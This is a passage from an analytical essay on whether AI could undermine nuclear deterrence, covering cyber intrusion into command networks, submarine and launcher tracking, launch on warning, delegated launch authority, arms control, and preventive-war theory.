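Dispersed mobile launchers fall between these extremes. A force that trains to retaliate after a week, as China's did in the exercise Li described, could wait out a network failure of several days. An interruption early in a crisis could do more damage, because China would still have to fit most of its warheads to its missiles.

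Gartzke and Lindsay think it unlikely that anyone would seriously plan to disable command networks without also striking the weapons. The opponent would eventually restore its communications and, expecting an attack, prepare to fire. Its repairs would also invalidate much of the intelligence the intrusion had relied on, so the attacker would have only one chance.

### Access that has to stay secret

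An intruder can easily lose access to a command network, because the defender can often end it by repairing the flaw the intruder used or by rearranging the network. Stuxnet, the software used against Iran's uranium-enrichment plant, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery in 2010. A routine equipment upgrade could also end an intruder's access without the defender ever learning of the intrusion. A radar satellite, by contrast, keeps working after a rival learns of it, so its owner can show the pictures to anyone, although launcher crews can hide from it.

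The attacker also cannot test such a weapon on its target the way a navy can test its sonar on a rival's patrols. Winter-Levy noted that a trial against a real nuclear network might look like the start of a first strike, so the attacker would have to rely on a model built from limited knowledge of a very secret target. Holmes (2020) similarly wrote in *Article Review 145* that secret weapons in general may perform poorly or fail completely if their users never practise under realistic conditions.

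Secrecy also makes the access hard to use for coercion. A government that threatened to stop its rival's missiles from launching would have to prove that it could. The rival would learn what to repair from detailed proof, but a vague claim would look like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that cyber operations are better suited to winning a war than to warning an opponent.

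The best-known Cold War example remains an allegation. East German intelligence sources claimed that in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic-warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for strategic nuclear forces. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that Washington would have concealed the programme because it offered a large advantage in war but the Soviet Union could apparently have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The Soviet Union may have done so for its nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

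Gartzke and Lindsay report that an East German officer obtained the documents, allegedly from a source in NATO. They infer that the programme was meant to support a first strike on Soviet forces, though they call the details sketchy. If the documents were genuine, they show that American planners wanted this capability, but not that it would have worked. Green and Long mention no Soviet response except possible repair of the networks.

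By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. It did so because the method was not unique and the Soviet Union would have found it difficult to change its procedures. Green and Long argue more generally in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary might be unable to counter it.

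AI could change this calculation if a model found new flaws as quickly as the opponent repaired old ones. Its owner could then reveal one flaw to prove the model's power and still have others in reserve. That was hardly possible when a tool like Stuxnet took years to build. The opponent would have reason to fear the model more than any single intrusion, and repairing one network would not end the danger. However, no public evidence shows that any state has such a supply of flaws in a nuclear network.

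### Hidden intrusions in a nuclear crisis

Gartzke and Lindsay's main argument is about what each side believes. Nuclear deterrence works partly because states can show their weapons without making them much less dangerous. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases, so both superpowers could roughly judge how much damage they would suffer in a war.

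A hidden intrusion into nuclear command and control destroys the two sides' shared understanding of who is stronger. The intruder knows it has an advantage and sees no need to back down in a crisis. The victim also stands firm because it trusts a deterrent that may no longer work. Their disagreement makes war more likely, even though neither side wants one.

The outcome therefore depends on what the victim discovers and whether it can repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish six situations:

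| What the target believes | Networks intact | Networks compromised |
|---|---|---|
| No one has broken in | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Someone has broken in, and it cannot fix the damage | The rival can bluff, or the target may rush to fire | The rival can coerce, or the target may rush to fire |
| Someone broke in, but it has fixed the damage | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

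A target that finds damage it cannot repair learns it is weaker than it thought. It might accept a compromise, then abandon the deal once its networks recover, or it might fire weapons it expects to lose the ability to use. If the target can repair the damage, doing so restores the balance of power, but the target now has evidence of its rival's hostile intentions. A false alarm can have similar effects, because the target acts on what it believes.

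Gartzke and Lindsay thought the most dangerous pairing was a strong state against a much weaker one, such as the United States against North Korea, because the stronger side could probably break into the weaker side's command systems and the weaker side might not notice. They thought a crisis between the United States and China would also be dangerous, but gave China a reasonable chance of detecting an intrusion. These judgements are ten years old, and Gartzke and Lindsay assumed that China's cyber defences were fairly weak. Overall, they estimated that attacks on command systems slightly increase a risk of nuclear war that was already very small.

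### Networks shared with conventional forces

A state that wants only to win a conventional war may still damage its opponent's nuclear command system, because some satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, points out that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these shared systems, even those in space or far from the fighting.

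Acton identifies two new ways such attacks could lead to nuclear war, besides the familiar fear of losing one's weapons in a first strike. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim takes an attack made for conventional purposes as preparation for a nuclear one. In the "damage-limitation window", a state plans to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by intercepting missiles or destroying them before launch. If it is losing the sensors it needs to do this, it may feel pressure to act while it still can.

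Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the idea that states will rush to use weapons they fear losing. They argue that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing nuclear escalation, and that such systems may strengthen deterrence. This record is reassuring about missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of weapon. It is weaker evidence about how a nuclear power would react to losing much of its warning network in a war with another nuclear power, because there is hardly any precedent for that.

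Where conventional and nuclear command systems are entangled, a narrow AI tool for disrupting conventional headquarters could reach nuclear communications without its operators intending it. The victim might have no quick way to tell whether the attack on its nuclear communications was deliberate.

### Tests of AI cyber ability

Governments and developers test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests them in simulated environments. OpenAI grades its own models under its Preparedness Framework, which covers dangerous capabilities and includes a Critical level for cybersecurity.

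Neither kind of assessment can settle whether a model could get into an isolated nuclear network. An attacker would first have to reach equipment that its owner keeps off public networks. Some of that equipment is old, specialised and secret, so a model would have had little chance to learn about it. The attacker would also have to stay hidden until a crisis and then disable several different systems at the right moment.

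Strong results could still worry a government assessing its own vulnerability, because they would suggest that skilled attacks need fewer experts and less time. A government that knows its networks contain old flaws might not be much reassured that no public test has targeted those networks.

### Finding flaws and keeping orders flowing

One reason to expect attackers to gain is that the networks are old. In 2015 Admiral Cecil Haney, who then commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress that the risk of failure was growing as parts of the system aged. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that the United States began a major modernisation in 2017, with more than $77 billion for replacing old analogue equipment. Hays expects digital equipment to be faster and more resilient, but also to create new weaknesses in software, radio links and supply chains.

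Repairs to such a system need more careful testing than repairs to an office network, because a hurried change might block a valid order or allow an invalid one. If AI found a flaw in days and a safe repair took months, the attacker would have time to exploit the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay add that newer nuclear powers may have networks easier to penetrate than America's.

Defenders can use the same AI, and they have an advantage because they can search their own designs, software and equipment directly for flaws that an outsider has to infer. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall, but expects nuclear states to spend heavily on protecting these networks with AI, separate channels and different software. An intruder would probably also need to keep its access for a long time, giving defenders more chances to detect it. Lindsay writes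 in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated".

Separate channels help because an attacker has to block all of them. If it has a 90% chance of blocking each of four independent channels, it has only about a 66% chance of blocking all four. The benefit disappears if the channels share a vulnerable component, since one flaw could then disable them all. A state should therefore care more about how different its channels are than how many it has.

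Some protections do not depend on digital networks. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after judging that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, Russia had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the national leadership. Cutting a state's normal communications would not reliably stop forces with these arrangements from retaliating.

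The argument that AI favors attackers is stronger for finding flaws in command and control systems than for preventing an entire nuclear force from retaliating. A large nuclear power with varied communication channels and standing instructions for its submarines could suffer a serious intrusion and still retaliate. A state with few channels, or one that must assemble its weapons during a crisis, is more vulnerable.

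An attacker might also mislead leaders without entering a nuclear network. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate recordings of political or military leaders, or use language models to spread disinformation tailored to distort warning signs. False information from conventional intelligence systems could reach nuclear decision-makers who do not know that AI helped produce it. Backup channels would not solve this problem, because they would still transmit a decision based on false information.

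### Suspected intrusion and delegated launch authority

A leader who suspects an intrusion may not know how far it extends. Investigators might find traces in one system but be unable to rule out an intrusion in others, and the methods used for spying can look much like preparations for disruption. To make sure that retaliation remains possible, the leader could give lower-ranking commanders launch authority before communications fail, so that a launch doesn't depend on an order that might not arrive. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and urged the "utmost discretion" in exercising it.

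Delegation weakens the "never" half of the always/never rule because more people can start a nuclear war, and each may have to act on less information than the national leader would have. Automating retaliation removes the risk that a frightened commander will launch, but it makes the decision depend on sensors and software, which can also fail.

Schneider and colleagues used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to test how people might respond. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong neighbour over a disputed region. In the first scenario, the neighbour had stirred up an uprising and taken over the region. In the second, it had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

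The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups: some had a way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, some were told that the neighbour could disable theirs, some had both conditions and some had neither. The researchers described the attack and the vulnerability in almost the same language. In both descriptions, the probability of success was high, but it was unclear how long the effect would last.

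Fear of vulnerability did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons. No team used them in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams that had only the cyberattack used them, compared with 11% of teams that had both the cyberattack and the vulnerability. No team without the cyberattack used them. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it had encouraged nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

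Overconfidence in the cyberattack was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the cyberattack used it, as did 92% of those with both conditions. Just over 30% of the teams without a cyberattack added one to their plans anyway. Players often combined the cyberattack with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear weapons by other means, which is how Gartzke and Lindsay expected governments to treat a brief advantage.

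Many vulnerable teams nevertheless chose to delegate or automate launch, though Schneider and colleagues give no count. One team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this policy. The policy might deter an intrusion, but a cyberattack, or a network fault that a local commander mistook for one, could then start a nuclear war.

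The game is an extreme case because Schneider and colleagues chose an unusually powerful cyberattack, which is unlikely to be possible unless a country's command system is highly centralised and has few backups. The players did not bear the consequences of their choices, and no opposing team responded to their moves. Both scenarios began during a crisis, so they provide little evidence about whether a government that discovered an intrusion in peacetime would attack the AI programme behind it.

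## Restoring survivability without attacking

A government that thinks AI has exposed its nuclear forces can try to protect them before it considers attacking anyone. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could gain the ability to disarm a rival within two to five years. On that timeline, the threatened government could move missile trucks out of their garrisons, which takes hours, but could not design and build a new class of submarine, which takes a decade or more.

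The table compares the main options, fastest first. The times are rough and assume a large nuclear power.

| Option | Time needed | Main cost | AI threat it answers | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher alert and dispersal | Hours to days | Wear on crews, vehicles and submarines | Submarine finding, launcher tracking | Looks like preparation for attack |
| Launch on warning | None if sensors exist; otherwise about a decade | Satellites and radars | Submarine finding and launcher tracking, indirectly, by saving silo missiles | War after a false alarm |
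| Delegated launch authority | Days | Little money | Command penetration | Mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Decoys and jamming | Weeks to years | Low for each decoy | Submarine finding, launcher tracking | Weapons become harder to count under a treaty |
| Defended bastions | Years | Ships and attack submarines tied down | Submarine finding | Conventional battles close to missile submarines |
| More launchers and warheads | About five years | High | Submarine finding, launcher tracking | Arms race |
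| Quieter submarines | A decade or more | Very high | Submarine finding | Less warning for the rival |
| New delivery systems | A decade or more | High | None directly; they evade missile defences | Nuclear weapons with no crew aboard |
| Arms control | Years | Concessions | Any of the three, if inspectors can verify it | Undetected cheating |

### Alert, launch on warning and delegated authority

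Dispersal increases the number of hidden targets an attacker must find. But it is hard to sustain, because vehicles wear out and submarines need maintenance. It also makes a force more dependent on communications that an intruder might disrupt.

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, which showed that its rockets could carry a nuclear weapon anywhere, and American leaders worried that missiles would destroy their bombers on the ground. As Pimpale recounts, they responded quickly by keeping some bombers in the air at all times and speeding up work on the Minuteman, a missile that crews could fire at short notice. They also built radars in the far north, which began working in 1961 and gave about 15 minutes' warning. The Minuteman and the radars began to make launch on warning practical.

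Launch on warning mainly saves silo missiles, which can compensate for submarines and mobile launchers the attacker has found. Sensors must detect the attack and alert leaders, who must identify the attacker and order a launch. Crews must then fire the missiles in time for them to get clear of the silos. If the alert arrives five minutes into an ICBM's 30-minute flight, 25 minutes remain for the other steps. If the attack comes from a submarine close to the coast, whose missiles could arrive in ten minutes, the same delay leaves only five. Launch on warning therefore works badly against the fastest attacks, and it relies on warning networks that a cyberattack might disable.

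It also invites war by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack after sunlight reflected off a cloud. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead. In 1980, by Pimpale's account, a caller woke the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He learned it was a false alarm about a minute before he planned to telephone President Carter.

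The United States long tried to keep the option of launching on warning without depending on it. A 1981 presidential directive called for bombers to be ready to launch on warning, because leaders could recall them, but said the United States would not rely on launching missiles that way. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. Uncertainty alone may deter an attacker, which cannot be sure the silos will still hold missiles when its warheads arrive.

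A leader can counter the threat to command networks by delegating launch authority, which takes only a signature. The Soviet Union delegated it more cautiously through Perimeter, its system for retaliating after the loss of the leadership. Accounts of how Perimeter worked differ, but in most of those that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* draws on, the system would detect a nuclear attack, try to reach the General Staff, and pass launch authority to local commanders if nobody answered. Pimpale describes a similar transfer to officers in a bunker, who could still decide not to fire. He cites a retired Soviet general who recalled that Moscow briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war too great. Requiring both a detected attack and a failure to reach the General Staff makes a mistaken launch less likely than standing permission to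 fire would.

A state that did automate retaliation could also use the system to deter others from intervening if it invaded another country. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this possibility on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. All read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that a computer would launch the weapons automatically, and others that people would control them. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made the parliamentarians nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the threat more believable. The effects were modest and the crisis was hypothetical, but the results give neighbours a reason to fear an automatic system even when its owner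 built it for defence.

### Why new undersea technology may favour the protector

Decoys, jamming and defended seas take longer to prepare, but they do not require anyone to fire early. They are central to Stefanick's argument that new undersea technology will protect missile submarines sooner than it exposes them. Hunters must find each submarine and follow it for weeks without being heard, often near the enemy's coast. The protector only has to break the pursuit, and it can use noisy, short-range equipment because it operates close to its own ports and air defences.

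A hunter using active sonar would give itself away with its own pulses, but the protector can put loud transmitters in one place and silent receivers in others. An intruding submarine will hear the pulses but will not know where the receivers are. A missile submarine can also steer past seabed sensors to draw a pursuer over them, which is part of the practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

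Decoys slow the search further. A simple decoy plays a recording of a real submarine. Because shallow water strips out the high-frequency detail of distant sounds, hunters may have to come close to recognise it as a fake. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres, though nobody outside Russia can confirm that it works. In Stefanick's calculation, ten attack submarines needed about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding each missile submarine. If decoys made them spend as long checking contacts as searching, they would need about 360 days, cancelling the benefit of doubling their detection range.

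China and Russia also have large stocks of naval mines, including Chinese ones that operators can control remotely. A fairly weak light at the sea surface could swamp the faint reflection that a satellite's lidar receives from deep water. Deceiving a radar satellite is harder because the jammer needs very accurate information about the satellite's position. AI could help generate false signals, which Stefanick expects to be better than recorded decoys but not to transform deception.

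Forces hunting submarines can copy many of these methods. Bryan Clark and Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute, whose work Stefanick cites, want the US Navy to use its own decoys, jammers and drones to fight its way into bastions. Defending a bastion also takes up ships, aircraft and attack submarines that China or Russia might want elsewhere. Drones and seabed sensors could reduce the number needed over time. American missile submarines do without most of this protection by hiding in the open ocean.

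The most serious danger comes from a conventional war. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines would enter the same waters as China's missile submarines, and Beijing might suspect that its deterrent was the target. A bastion makes missile submarines harder to destroy but puts them close to the fighting.

### More missiles, quieter submarines and new delivery systems

If a state builds more launchers and warheads, an attacker has more to destroy. China has roughly tripled its stockpile since 2020, which suggests that a rich state can add hundreds of weapons within Pimpale's time frame of two to five years. Extra missiles do not help if an intruder can stop the launch order, and they may lead the rival to build more of its own.

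Quieting submarines takes longer. Stefanick compares it with China's long struggle to build advanced jet engines, which also require precise manufacturing and skilled technicians. China eventually succeeded by concentrating money and people on engines, and he thinks it could do the same with submarines. But once a submarine is quieter than the sea around it, further quieting barely shortens the range at which hunters can hear it. A very quiet missile submarine can also approach an enemy coast and fire with little warning, which can give the enemy a reason to adopt launch on warning.

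Russia has invested in unusual delivery systems to get past missile defences, including gliding warheads that manoeuvre at hypersonic speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. These weapons help after launch, but they do little to protect a submarine or truck that an attacker has already found. They can also reduce the size of a salvo. According to Pimpale, Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three Avangard gliders. He doubts that Poseidon works as claimed and notes that it could reach only coastal targets, where sonar and ordinary torpedoes might stop it.

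Pimpale also considers a last resort, in which a state would explode nuclear bombs on its own soil to spread radioactive fallout abroad. The bombs would not have to penetrate missile defences, but most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the state would mainly be threatening to kill its own people.

### The cost-exchange argument

Pimpale thinks AI could defeat a build-up by changing what each side pays. The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of adding a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If the threatened state can build a missile for $1 million and its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, a hundred more missiles cost the state $100 million and stopping them costs the rival $1 billion. The rival would lose this race even if it were several times richer.

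Now suppose AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million. The same hundred interceptors then cost $10 million, and the threatened state must spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spends.

The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. At the success rate Pimpale gives for current American interceptors, the rival would need about four for each warhead. Stopping a $1 million missile would then cost $400,000, so the rival would still have the cost advantage. But if each missile released three warheads or convincing decoys, the rival would need 12 interceptors, costing $1.2 million, and the threatened state would regain it.

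It is uncertain whether interceptors could become this cheap. Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48% of their budgets on research and 21 to 22% on administration. If AI made both free, costs would fall by about half to two-thirds, far less than the hundredfold drop in the example. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale argues that parts could become much cheaper too. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may be worth only a few thousand.

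His more detailed estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* are less dramatic than the example. An American interceptor costs about $70 million and its silo about $21 million. He expects AI to cut the interceptor's cost to $3 million but barely reduce the silo's, because building a silo takes concrete and manual labour. The pair would then cost $24 million instead of $91 million. Several interceptors could share a launch site, and each could release many small kill vehicles, the parts that hit warheads. With 20 on each interceptor, the cost would be about $1.2 million per kill vehicle, still 12 times the figure in the example.

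Interceptors in orbit look cheaper, as Pimpale estimates that a constellation of 100,000 would cost roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. But most would be over the wrong part of the world when a missile was launched, and he acknowledges that a submarine firing ten or more missiles in quick succession could use up the interceptors within range.

He also assumes that the threatened state's costs stay the same. He puts the current American lead over China in AI at about seven months, and a country that close behind would soon make its own missiles more cheaply. The argument works only if the lead lasts for years, which he thinks is possible if AI laboratories guard their secrets better and the leader's AI speeds up its own development.

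Cheap production would also weaken part of Stefanick's case. The fleet of 100,000 tracking drones that he considers impractical might become affordable, but a submarine's crew might still hear the drones signalling to one another.

Stefanick and Pimpale do agree that the threatened state would probably see such a project coming. An ocean-wide tracking network or a large missile shield would take years to build, and the work would be visible. This happened with American missile defence during the Cold War. In the late 1950s planners were designing a system against a few dozen Soviet missiles, but by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds. In 1967 Washington cut the plan back to a thin defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack.

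### What the Soviet Union and China chose

The Soviet response to American submarine hunting is the clearest case of a state repairing an exposed deterrent. After its spies revealed how noisy its submarines were, the Soviet Union made them quieter and kept its missile submarines nearer home, in areas known as bastions. Stefanick ties Russia's continued use of bastions to the risk that American attack submarines will detect its boats as they leave port. In 1986 the US Navy confirmed the danger when it published a strategy of attacking Soviet missile submarines in their bastions throughout a war. The quieting eventually worked, and in 2021 an American general told Congress that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as America's.

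Schwartz and Horowitz write that Moscow, fearing a disarming strike, also built the backup command system Perimeter to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed its leaders. Yet according to Pimpale, the Soviet Union relied less on launch on warning than the United States did, partly because it trusted its silos and mobile launchers to survive. Geography was another reason, since Soviet radars would have confirmed an attack too late. The Soviet case gives some support to the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states confident in their second strike take fewer dangerous risks.

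That confidence has faded. In 2024 President Putin announced that Russia might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable information that a massive air and space attack had been launched and was crossing its border. Russia has also rebuilt its early-warning system.

The evidence about China's motives is weaker. China first worked on early warning between 1964 and 1982, when it feared the Soviet Union, and the work slowed as relations improved, which suggests that Beijing adjusts to threats. China resumed this work in the 2010s and now has infrared satellites and large radars. According to a Chinese military document, China could fire after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads explode. Pimpale links these changes to China's rise as a superpower and does not trace them to any particular American tracking system.

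The silo fields are consistent with a fear of counterforce strikes, but tracking need not be the only reason for them. Silos are easy to find, so they protect missiles only by giving an attacker more targets and by making a quick launch possible. A government might build them because it had lost faith in hiding its missile trucks, or because it wanted a larger arsenal for status or more warheads to overwhelm American missile defences.

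China's undersea sensors have a clearer purpose. A Carnegie Endowment study that Stefanick quotes describes better knowledge of what is happening underwater as a key capability for protecting China's missile submarines.

### Sanctuaries and limits on tracking

A submarine sanctuary would be a sea area where states agreed not to hunt one another's missile submarines. David Logan, whom Stefanick cites, suggests a one-sided version in which Washington might limit its operations against Chinese missile submarines. This would reduce the risk of nuclear escalation, but Washington could lose some advantages in a conventional war.

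Verification would be difficult because a good attack submarine leaves no evidence that it entered an area. China could watch for intruders with its own sensors, but if those sensors worked well, it would have less need for the agreement. To prove a violation, it would also have to reveal what its sensors could detect.

The United States would have some reason to agree, since its attack submarines are scarce and would be needed for other missions in a war. But China's likely patrol areas include parts of the South and East China Seas. A sanctuary there could shelter Chinese attack submarines during a war over Taiwan, and no American president would readily accept that. A smaller sanctuary might be easier to negotiate, but submarines in it would be easier to find if the agreement collapsed.

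A treaty could instead limit the systems that find weapons. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Other countries can count satellites and large interceptor sites, but they cannot see what software analyses the images. He worries, for example, that the United States might secretly turn the Starlink communications satellites into a radar network. Better software could also help the permitted satellites track weapons more effectively, so a fixed cap would weaken over time. A promise to stay out of nuclear command networks would be even harder to check, because a successful intruder leaves as little trace as possible.

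Nuclear treaties were easier to verify than an agreement on AI would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. The two had different warhead arrangements, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no comparable test. Researchers are learning to examine the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

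Pimpale proposes using AI systems as inspectors that could examine secret facilities, report whether they found a violation, and then have their memories erased. Human inspectors from the weaker country would help at first, under close supervision by the stronger country. This might protect secrets, but the weaker country would still need to be sure that the stronger one had not tampered with the inspecting software.

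Even perfect verification would not give the country leading in AI a reason to sign a treaty. Pimpale points out that past arms-control treaties worked when they burdened both sides about equally, whereas an AI leader might expect its position to improve every year. He thinks it would demand large concessions, such as minerals, access to markets or the weaker country's claims in space. To make its promise believable, the leader could hand over older missile designs or AI models that the weaker country would be free to use if the leader cheated.

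Pimpale may underestimate the leader's interest in a deal. A frightened rival might adopt launch on warning or let local commanders fire its missiles, and a mistake would kill people in the leading country too. The leader also cannot be certain that its advantage will last. The United States has a particular reason to consider limits on submarine tracking, because it keeps more than half of its deployed warheads at sea. It has no mobile land-based missiles, so it would gain much less from a limit on tracking them and would probably want something in return.

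Smaller agreements avoid some of these problems. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear powers to join a binding ban on automated launch and to write it into their own laws. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, since no state would show others its launch software, but think a public promise would give states more to lose by cheating. The leading state would give up little under such a ban because it would keep its sensors, so the ban would not make the weaker state's launchers or submarines harder to find.

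Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for full AI arms control and recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which share information without limiting weapons. One proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would tell one another about the autonomous military systems they had deployed, so they could recognise a drone accident near a missile submarine before either side treated it as an attack.

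## Weighing preventive sabotage or strikes

A government may conclude that decoys, extra missiles and treaties will come too late to save its deterrent, and consider stopping the rival's AI project instead. Its nuclear forces still work at that stage, so its position is stronger than it expects it to be a few years later.

### Why a weakening state might attack

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree about which is stronger should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained why they may still fail. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep to today's terms, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Its rival can foresee this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon calls this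 a commitment problem.

In his model, a rising state and a declining state divide a benefit, such as territory or influence, each year. Suppose the whole benefit is worth 1 a year, and both states value next year's benefit at 90% of this year's. Controlling the whole benefit forever is then worth 10. The winner of a war takes all of it, and fighting reduces the declining state's total by 2. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 60% chance from next year onwards.

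- If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70% of 10, minus 2, which is 5.
- If it waits, the rising state will demand so much next year that giving in is barely better than fighting. From then on, the declining state's share will be worth only 40% of 10, minus 2, which is 2. Even if it receives the entire benefit this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8.

The declining state therefore attacks, although a lasting agreement would leave both sides better off. If the declining state kept 70% of the benefit forever, it would have 7 instead of 5. The rising state would have 3, as much as it could expect to win in a war this year, without the losses from fighting. But the rising state cannot guarantee that it will still accept 30% next year.

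In general, the declining state gains by attacking when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *C* is the harm war does to the declining state, and δ is the value of next year's benefit relative to this year's. The formula applies if the declining state would keep some share in later years. In the example, 0.24 exceeds 0.02.

A preventive attack is worthwhile only if the shift in power is large and sudden. With the other figures unchanged, the rising state's chance of winning must jump from 30% to about 36% in one year. Sonar software that improves gradually, as Sanchez expects, might never cause such a jump.

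The losses from fighting matter too. If the declining state's losses were 8 instead of 2, it would expect to end up with −1 and would accept almost any peace. In a nuclear war, losses could easily exceed the value of everything the two sides are disputing. So although a nuclear power has a motive to act against another under Fearon's argument, it will probably do so only if it thinks it can keep the attack from growing into a nuclear war.

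Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil. Similarly, a Chinese leader who was sure that Washington would never launch a disarming strike could still worry about what Washington would demand over Taiwan, and American assurances of peaceful intent would not remove that worry.

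Fearon points to two ways to avoid a preventive attack. The rising state can transfer some sources of its strength to its rival, and may even have an incentive to do so. Alternatively, the declining state could commit itself to fight later instead of giving in, which would preserve its bargaining power. Automated retaliation is a commitment of this kind.

Pre-emptive war can also result from a commitment problem. Fearon compares the situation to that of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Between states, no peace is self-enforcing if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with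 the same weapons for years. He considers preventive motives more common, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism produces both pre-emptive and preventive war.

An AI system for finding nuclear weapons could create the preventive motive while its owner is building it and the pre-emptive one once it works. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that earlier weapons, such as ICBMs, arrived slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces, and that a sudden American lead in AI could leave them too little time to do so. If the United States had fully developed ICBMs in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, the post argues, Washington would have been tempted to strike before Moscow diversified its forces, and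 Moscow to strike before Washington could act. The post's scenario is superintelligent AI automating all military research, and a single narrow system would be a much smaller shock. The post also suggests that even a large American lead probably would not disarm China.

### Suspicion of hidden programmes

In Fearon's model, the two states know each other's strength. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) examine what happens when a state can hide the source of its future strength. They start by observing that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make. If a rival can see such an investment, it can threaten preventive war, and the threat is enough to stop the investment and keep the peace.

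A state that can hide the investment may be tempted to complete the project and present its rival with a finished capability. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a project exists. A reply on Duck of Minerva, a website about international relations, explains that the rival has an opportunity to attack because the investment strengthens the target only after a delay, during which an attack would still bring acceptable losses. The reply was part of a discussion of Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 partly because it suspected weapons programmes. It afterwards found no active nuclear programme.

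A search that finds nothing may do little to calm a suspicious government. Suppose the government puts the chance of a secret project at 20%, and its spies would find a real project 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 9%.

Pimpale describes the leading state's choice between secrecy and openness. Building a disarming capability in secret prevents the rival from preparing countermeasures, but the plan fails if spies discover it. Building openly might make the rival give in without a war, but it also gives the rival time to respond. Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that secrecy also endangers the builder, because a rival that suspects something may attack on weak evidence. This risk is greatest when signs of the project leak out but outsiders can't tell how far it has progressed, since a completely hidden project would cause no alarm.

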